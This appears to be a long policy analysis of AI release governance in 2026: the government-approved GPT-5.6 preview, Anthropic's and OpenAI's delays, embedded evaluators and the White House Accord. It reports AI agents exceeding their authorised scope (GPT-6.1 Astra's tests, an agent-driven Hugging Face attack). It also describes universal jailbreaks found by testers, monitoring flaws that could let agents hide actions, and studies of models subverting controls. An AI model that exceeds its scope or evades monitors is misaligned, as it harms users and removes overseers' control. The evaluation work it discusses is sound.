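A developer that doubts whether a model's safeguards will hold can release it first to a few customers it knows. This kind of staged release falls between releasing the model to everyone and withholding it. It requires decisions about who gets access, who approves them, what evidence to gather in the meantime, and what ends the stage.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June 2026, to about 20 approved partners. It released the model to the public 13 days later.

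### The request and the list

On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of conversations with ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Stan described the concern behind it as cybersecurity. It probably wasn't a complete surprise, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

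Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that the government approved them. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies. ONCD's withheld letters about cleared partners, the earliest dated 25 June, also suggest government approval.

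The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the list favoured power companies, security firms or OpenAI's largest customers.

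The model comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI treated all three as High for cyber and biological risk, one level below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. Sol therefore needed strong safeguards under OpenAI's scale, but not the controls that Astra later received. The government did not say which test result worried it or what scale it was using.

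OpenAI and the government agreed on a gradual release but disagreed about who should choose the customers. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI warned in its announcement that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. In the same announcement, however, it supported a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

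### What the limited period found

At the start of this stage, OpenAI reported that officials supported a broad release soon, unless further testing raised concerns. This was the closest thing to a published criterion for ending the stage, but it does not specify what would count as a concern or who could raise one.

CAISI ran the tests. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) recounted that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government was satisfied, citing a single unnamed source. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately responded to questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model on 9 July.

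Altman then said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part, and that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve (Quartz, 2026). In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he said OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result, without naming any. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so its side of the exchange stayed private.

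The best public evidence of what changed is in two system cards. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the limited period and a revised version, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on the day of the public release. The table compares their chapters on safeguards.

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period" | Sufficient for general availability |
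| Computing time spent on automated attacks | Over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or the equivalent | The same |
| Success rate of the best universal jailbreak those attacks found | 10% at first, 0% after repairs | The same |
| Share of high-risk cyber cases that the monitors caught in a deliberately hard test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Attacks by private testing firms | No results | Four firms, starting on 3 June; OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch |
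| Attacks by UK AISI | No results | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The numbers that appear in both cards hardly changed, so they do not explain why safeguards used for a release to 20 customers on 26 June were sufficient for a release to everyone on 9 July. The new results come from outside testers, and UK AISI's are the most worrying. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. With these jailbreaks, the model could carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

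UK AISI's testers had help that a criminal would not, because they could read OpenAI's exact policy and the monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. When FAR.AI attacked Sol later in July, it found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI also relies on account monitoring, since a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, which may reveal a suspicious pattern. These are fair reasons not to treat UK AISI's result as a forecast of public misuse. But the most important safeguard finding that OpenAI published with the public release was a reason for caution, and neither OpenAI nor the government cited it as grounds for widening access.

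According to the July card, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model. This stricter blocking may be one of Altman's "many changes", although OpenAI did not connect the two.

Little has been published about the partners' own experience. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post announcing the public release, credits trusted partners with helping to "pressure-test defenses". It does not report how many attacks the safeguards stopped during the preview or how many honest requests they refused, although measuring the effect on honest users was one of the preview's stated aims. Its figures from early customers are about productivity. Lovable, an app builder, reported about 25% fewer steps per task and 15% fewer stuck runs. The government may have had good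 evidence from CAISI for its decision, but no published finding from the partners' use of the model supports that decision.

### Restrictions that developers designed

Anthropic had already run a limited release, giving Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme opens more of a model's hacking ability to people and organisations that OpenAI has verified.

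| Decision | GPT-5.6 preview | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | About 20 undisclosed organisations | Organisations doing defensive work, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Verified security researchers, defenders and businesses |
| Who approves them? | The government, on Altman's account | Anthropic at first; Commerce also controlled the list when Mythos 5 returned in June | OpenAI |
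| What evidence comes in? | CAISI's tests, outside attacks on the safeguards and partners' feedback | Partners' reports, such as Amazon's on Fable 5 | Identity checks and continued monitoring of accounts |
| What ends the restriction? | Government clearance | Anthropic offers the public a more protected model and keeps Mythos restricted | Nothing; it is a permanent tier of access |

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict a dangerous ability while keeping the rest of the model generally available. Anthropic releases two versions of one model, Mythos 5 for partners and Fable 5 for everyone. OpenAI uses settings instead, so a verified defender who asks GPT-5.6 to analyse malware or confirm that a patch works gets fewer refusals than an ordinary user. The highest-risk requests remain blocked for everyone. OpenAI later restricted Astra's most advanced cyber uses in a similar way.

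The GPT-5.6 preview was much less targeted. It withheld the whole model from unapproved customers, even for tasks such as formatting a spreadsheet, and it covered Luna, the cheapest version, as well as Sol. If the government was worried only about hacking, it could have asked OpenAI to limit the advanced cyber functions to verified users and release everything else.

The government could reply that this works only if the safeguards can separate the two kinds of use. A user with a universal jailbreak gets the restricted abilities without being verified, and UK AISI kept finding such jailbreaks. A list of approved customers also protects against unforeseen failures, because people who aren't on the list cannot attack the safeguards at all. This is a good argument for withholding Sol until testers had finished. It is weaker for Luna, which scored 33.2% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench,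 compared with 73.5% for Sol and 47.9% for GPT-5.5, a model already on sale.

The trusted access programme also has clearer rules than the GPT-5.6 list, which companies had no published way to apply to join. Individuals verify their identity, and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI told individual members to secure their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or return to ordinary access. A similar programme for biology admits only vetted organisations and reviews what they intend to do. OpenAI can still turn someone down unfairly, but applicants at least know what to submit and where.

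### Who benefits from early access

The strongest reason for staging a release is that it gives defenders time to prepare, though how much this helps depends on who they are. If a browser maker uses the model to find a flaw and releases a fix, everyone who uses the browser is safer. If a bank uses the model to find a mistake in its own network, only the bank is safer. A list meant to give defenders time should therefore start with organisations that maintain widely used software, which is a reasonable defence of Glasswing's choice of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The GPT-5.6 list may have followed the same logic, but the secrecy makes that impossible to check.

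Early access helps organisations less if they are slow to repair their systems. UK AISI tested Sol on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak defences, once it was inside and had instructions to attack. A small clinic with one part-time technician would typically have such a network. It was unlikely to be among the 20 partners, and even if the partners had produced repairs, 13 days would have given it little time to install them.

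OpenAI, by contrast, believed that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended systems, and that defenders should use this advantage before it shrank. On that view, every day of restriction did harm, because security teams outside the list had to work with weaker tools. The two arguments lead to opposite policies, and the right one can depend on the model. If a model mostly speeds up repairs, defenders should get it widely and quickly, but if it can turn each new repair into an attack within an hour, defenders need a head start, because attackers could study the repair and strike those who had not yet installed it.

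Staging also contains harm. OpenAI knew all 20 customers and could quickly cut off any of them, whereas the public release opened the model to anyone with an eligible account. But a customer's employee can still misuse the model, or someone can steal the employee's password. Limiting access also matters less once attackers can get similar help elsewhere. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, and the public could not use Mythos Preview. The limited release of Sol therefore probably kept something valuable from attackers for two weeks.

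The restriction mainly disadvantaged those who were left out. A software company on the list could build products with GPT-5.6 while its competitors waited, and a government that approves customers one by one decides who gets that advantage. Even an official with no favourites will find it easier to clear a large American firm with a security department and a Washington office than a start-up with nine employees. The risk of favouritism increases if the government has a financial interest in the developer. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed on the day of the public release that talks about a possible government stake in OpenAI were continuing.

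Foreign customers seem to have waited as well. When OpenAI announced the public release date, it said it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, which suggests that access had been largely American until then. A hospital in Leeds may run the same software as one in Chicago, and attackers can reach both, so approving only American customers leaves some foreign systems undefended against attacks on the same flaws.

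The excluded firms faced these disadvantages for only thirteen days. The disadvantages would be more serious if every new model went first to customers on a government list, because the same firms would start late each time.

### What 20 customers can reveal

Supporters of staged release also expect developers to learn from real use. A developer can learn a lot about honest users from a small group of trusted customers, but almost nothing about malicious users.

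Suppose that one user in 10,000 wants to do harm. A million users would include about 100 such people, but the chance that 20 randomly chosen users include even one is about 0.2% (1 − 0.9999^20). Vetting should lower that chance further. A developer that saw no misuse from 20 approved customers would therefore learn very little about its safeguards, because it would expect to see none even if they were useless.

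The result is also a poor guide to how common malicious users are. If all 20 behaved well and were a random sample of the public, the share of malicious users could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If one in 10,000 users were malicious, the developer would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one malicious user.

Each customer in the GPT-5.6 preview was an organisation, and many people may have used each account. If 500 employees at each of the 20 companies had access, that would be 10,000 people, and at the same rate the chance that at least one was malicious would rise to about 63%. But employees whose employer can see what they type are not much like anonymous members of the public. An employee with bad intentions would have good reason to wait two weeks for the public release and open a private account.

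Honest use is far easier to study than misuse. If each of the 20 customers sent 1,000 ordinary requests a day for 13 days, OpenAI would have 260,000 requests to examine. If safeguards wrongly blocked one in 1,000, there would be about 260 mistakes, enough to show which kinds of work the safeguards disrupt. The sample would still leave out students, hobbyists and most small businesses, whose requests may differ.

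Developers learn about misuse mainly from people they ask to attack the model. Within hours, UK AISI found what 20 well-behaved customers might never have found. The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards were also looking for a way around them. The private testing firms had been attacking GPT-5.6 since 3 June, more than three weeks before any approved customer received it. A developer could have gained most of the preview's evidence about misuse by giving only testers access for the same two weeks, but defenders would then have had no early access.

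A developer would learn more about misuse by expanding access gradually. It should still expect no malicious users among 2,000, but about 20 among 200,000, which is far fewer than it would face after a full release. On 8 July, Stan still put the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public the next day and planned to reach full availability within 24 hours, so it had almost no time with an intermediate number of users, when real misuse begins to appear.

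### When a limited stage should start and end

There were still no binding standards for releasing models like GPT-5.6 when the government cleared it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. For a release limited to approved customers, this would mean writing down, before the first customer gets access, the reason for the limit and the result that would end it.

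The reason for limiting release to approved customers should be a safety concern that limited access can help resolve or make less serious. "The model is powerful" is too vague, because it will still be true when the stage ends. "Testers can still find a universal jailbreak in a few hours" is specific enough to test again two weeks later. "Browser makers need time to repair the flaws this model has found" also works, and it would help determine which customers to approve.

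It would be better to end the stage when a universal jailbreak takes a set amount of effort to find than to wait until nobody can find one. Waiting might keep every model restricted forever, since OpenAI and Anthropic both think that some jailbreaks will always exist. For example, the stage could end when two independent teams have each spent 200 hours attacking the final safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The 200-hour figure is arbitrary, and a regulator would have to choose it according to how much damage the model could do. GPT-5.6 would have failed this test in every round that UK AISI reported, and OpenAI would have known in advance what it had to fix.

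A time limit would protect the developer from testers who never finish. For example, after 30 days the government would have to agree to a wider release or explain in writing which condition the model had failed. The government would also need a rule for what to do if the risk turns out to be higher during this stage, such as when a partner loses control of its account or a tester finds that the model is more capable than anyone thought. The June arrangement had no public plan for that. If CAISI had found something alarming on the tenth day, the 20 partners would already have had the model.

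## Developers' own decisions and outside checks

The government's two interventions in June were exceptions. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each held models back on their own judgement. Both companies also began giving outside evaluators access, on terms they had a large part in setting.

### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, staff test a model, and the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior management then decides. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the public learns much more about models that pass than about those that don't.

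In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular Risk Reports, which its own staff write. It issued one that month and another in August. Earlier versions of the policy left the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. Those versions also let staff report suspected breaches anonymously.

A published risk report can still leave out much of the evidence behind it. One section of Anthropic's February report covered automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. The evaluator METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark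 each place where unpublished evidence informed its conclusions, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

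An AI agent exceeds its scope when, for example, someone asks it to repair one program and it also changes the passwords on the server. Filters that block harmful requests are little help here, because the request itself is harmless. OpenAI had to rely on the model to stay within scope and on monitoring of its actions.

The public accounts of the decision give no failure rate, description of the tasks or pass mark, so "reliably" could mean many things. If people gave the model a million tasks a day and it overstepped in one of every thousand, it would cause 1,000 incidents daily. Most might be trivial, such as tidying a folder nobody had mentioned, but a few might resemble the attack on Hugging Face. A useful pass mark would therefore need a rate for each level of severity. Another developer whose model oversteps in 1% of tests can't tell from OpenAI's decision whether OpenAI would have released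 that model.

OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to *AI #196* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. If OpenAI gave both versions the same scope tests, the results would show roughly how much misbehavior it accepts in a model it releases. It could publish them without helping attackers much, because they describe how often the model misbehaves, not how to make it misbehave.

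### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and some coverage conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six-week delay as applying to a public release. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, and CNN, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, both reported that it applied to the initial training of Anthropic's next model. Anthropic had separately paused some releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough.

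| What Anthropic delayed | Its reason | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of some new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below its own standard | Better classifiers; no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Initial training of the next model, from November to January | More time for security and alignment; no particular incident | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress by January; otherwise it may extend the delay |
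| Use of newly trained models in research on their successors | To limit AI's ability to improve itself without human involvement | 14 days, as an experiment |

Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A standard that rises with capability makes sense, because each request that slips through does more damage if the model is better at hacking. None of these reports gives a figure for the standard, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the paused models fell short of something like the 99% block rate that Anthropic announced in June or whether the company now wants a higher one.

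The condition for starting the training run is even less definite. Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing environments to protect model weights, and started replacing outside software with its own. These figures measure effort but don't show how many flaws remain, and a single exploitable flaw could be enough for someone to steal the weights.

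Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, though, and Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months.

Progress at the company had also sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. On that estimate, six weeks of work in late 2026 produces about as much improvement as 12 weeks did in late 2025. The faster pace means that the delay sets Anthropic back further, but also that safety staff have to prepare for a larger jump in capability in each month they gain.

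### How far to trust a developer's judgement

Developers usually know their models far better than anyone else. Their staff have seen every stage of training, can rerun a doubtful test overnight, and can ask the engineer who built a monitor why it missed something. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. A regulator would probably have needed longer just to learn that a decision was needed.

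Outsiders also lose time because they depend on the company for evidence. METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The investigation took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to a Reuters report in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express).

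Yet developers may not find every fault in a system they know well. In the summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex programming agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks in the spring attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and also found several new weaknesses.

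Commercial pressure is another reason for outside checks. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its new shareholders expect growth. It announced the delays 11 days later, which is some evidence that it can resist this pressure. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. A one-day price change has many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delays as a disaster. They might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

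A developer can also change its own rules. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) explained that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

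This is a reasonable objection to a promise that binds only one company. A developer that stopped for a year while two rivals passed it would lose sales, and probably some of its influence on how others build AI. But the new condition makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company has the most reason to skimp on safety. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a significant lead will be uncommon.

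thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a list of complaints about the company from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including the dropped commitment. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote that framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its fuller policy alongside it. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that he regarded as evidence of good faith, including very strict filtering of biology requests, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a great deal.

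Outsiders can learn something from those decisions about the people who run Anthropic today, but the decisions don't bind the company next year. Anthropic likewise began the November delay without any published obligation to do so and could end it without breaking one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns at both companies. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and called the temporary changes only a good first step.

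Amodei wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to make outside testing mandatory.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at an AI developer, with access to internal models and staff. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

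An evaluator working inside the company, unlike a tester with a few days of outside access, can watch the model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and ask staff what worries them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that such evaluators could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. That would partly answer the complaint that developers evaluate their own models.

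NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some of it. The third, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage.

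OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In a newsletter post, thezvi quotes the terms and collects the main objections to them.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
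| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic will consider wider access after the review |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Model evaluations, attacks on models and safeguards, and whether models behave as intended | Details still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could work against their developers in secret, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; models, training data and monitoring records |
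| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and saved versions of the model from that run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a second study of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, mainly to help its own staff |

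In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI's largest run is therefore a sensible place for METR to look. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Calvin called the arrangement extremely narrow but thought the four projects were reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

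Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The four evaluators are working under short pilot agreements, cannot read the company's Slack, where much of the daily discussion happens, and can speak to only some staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given that Altman had already made the promise in public.

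Balesni has a grievance against the company, but he saw the negotiations, and his account fits the published terms. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers for sharing information improperly during a safety project with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who saw them may be reluctant to speak frankly to an evaluator, which would limit what the evaluator could learn even if free to interview anyone.

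OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with access that depends on what each evaluation needs. A good study of one training run can teach more than unlimited access without a clear question. Apollo, for example, will test four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that models do not subvert controls even under strong tests, that they have not done so during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. If Apollo found any of these claims false, OpenAI would have to rethink how it uses its models internally.

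None of these first studies addresses whether OpenAI was right to release or withhold a particular model. Transluce's second study comes closest, since it will cover how test results inform release decisions. An embedded evaluator present in September could have reported how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope and whether managers had agreed beforehand on an acceptable rate.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and neither has given them power to stop a release. A company could refuse access to a harsh critic or decline to renew its agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident had influenced some of their drafting and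 redaction choices.

Money can affect independence too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* discloses that developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Accenture, by contrast, earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation. A firm with that much money at stake can hire many testers, but it may hesitate to announce that a product its clients are adopting is unsafe.

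Goodfire's independence is also open to question. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company.

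### What evaluators may publish

In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in the article carried by The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. Anthropic replied that it was not accurate to describe all its discussions as seeking significant control, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

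The terms Anthropic gave METR a week later were better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed something.

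METR soon had to use its right to disclose redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

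Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a study of how AI speeds up research inside one company will contain much that competitors would want to copy. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and readers who can't see that evidence have to trust METR's interpretation. The estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast therefore depends more on METR's reputation than a published calculation would.

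Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses a different problem, how Apollo may use private conversations. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need the monitor's logs or OpenAI's formal confirmation to report it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

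Requiring confirmation keeps rumours out of the report, which is fair to OpenAI. It also gives the company some control over the evidence staff are best placed to provide. They often know about skipped tests or rushed meetings that left no record. Transluce is more restricted, because it cannot publish results about internal-only models.

Evaluators have proposed their own terms. METR wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. Those terms would address many of the objections to OpenAI's agreements, but would not by themselves settle which technical details should be protected.

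In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying about what they saw. They should be able to examine the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' interpretation. She accepts that protecting intellectual property will prevent them from doing this fully. Publishing the evidence also lets other developers copy a method that works, and it exposes evaluators who have been too easy on a company.

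### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but does not specify how evaluators should do their work. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

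Administration officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House announced dates for some of the measures, which CNA (2026) reported.

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that they don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
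- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

The controls address the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But the announcement does not specify what the minimum standards must contain or whether all six companies will share them. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so some auditors may start work before their client has decided what they should check.

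Without a common standard, an auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether the published scores match the records, whether monitors were running when the company said they were, and whether the company followed its own policy. The auditor can't certify that a model is safe enough to release, because there is no agreed definition of "safe enough".

Checking companies against their own policies can favor the one with weaker safeguards. For example, two developers might each plant 100 forbidden actions in their agents' work to see how many their monitors catch. The first developer's policy requires 95, and its monitor catches 93. The second's policy requires 70, and its monitor catches 75. An auditor would have to report that only the second complied with its policy, although the first has the better monitor. A company worried about its audit could pass by lowering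 its own requirement.

Many of the claims companies now make would be hard to audit even on those terms. Cotra argues that statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cases in a difficult test, and an auditor could check that figure by repeating the test. OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to audit because it is a judgement, and an auditor who disagreed could only offer a different one.

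For now, Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions than certify companies' existing claims. An investigator might ask how often a company's agents exceed their authority and design several ways to find out. The results could later support a common standard. Such investigations would be a better use of the Accord's auditors than certifying compliance with unpublished rules, but the companies would have to give them enough time and access to find embarrassing problems.

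thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports and independent audits of them, but doubts that either would constrain a company determined to get around them. Such a company could write a long report that covers every required heading and tells the auditor very little. Mowshowitz values the current reports partly because they sometimes contain findings that embarrass the developers. A company that disclosed only what the rules demanded might have fewer embarrassing findings to report and look safer as a result.

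State lawmakers have also taken up outside auditing, with an audit requirement in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A legal requirement would apply even to companies that chose not to sign the Accord, and a registry could exclude unqualified firms if it set real entry requirements. Auditors would still need a common test and a minimum result before they could compare different developers' models.

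## Were the government's decisions political or technical?

Without a common standard, auditors can't fairly compare two developers, and officials can't easily prove that they treated them fairly. This has made it easier to claim that the US government restricted models for political reasons, meaning that officials would have decided differently about the same model with the same test results if another company had made it or the political situation had been different.

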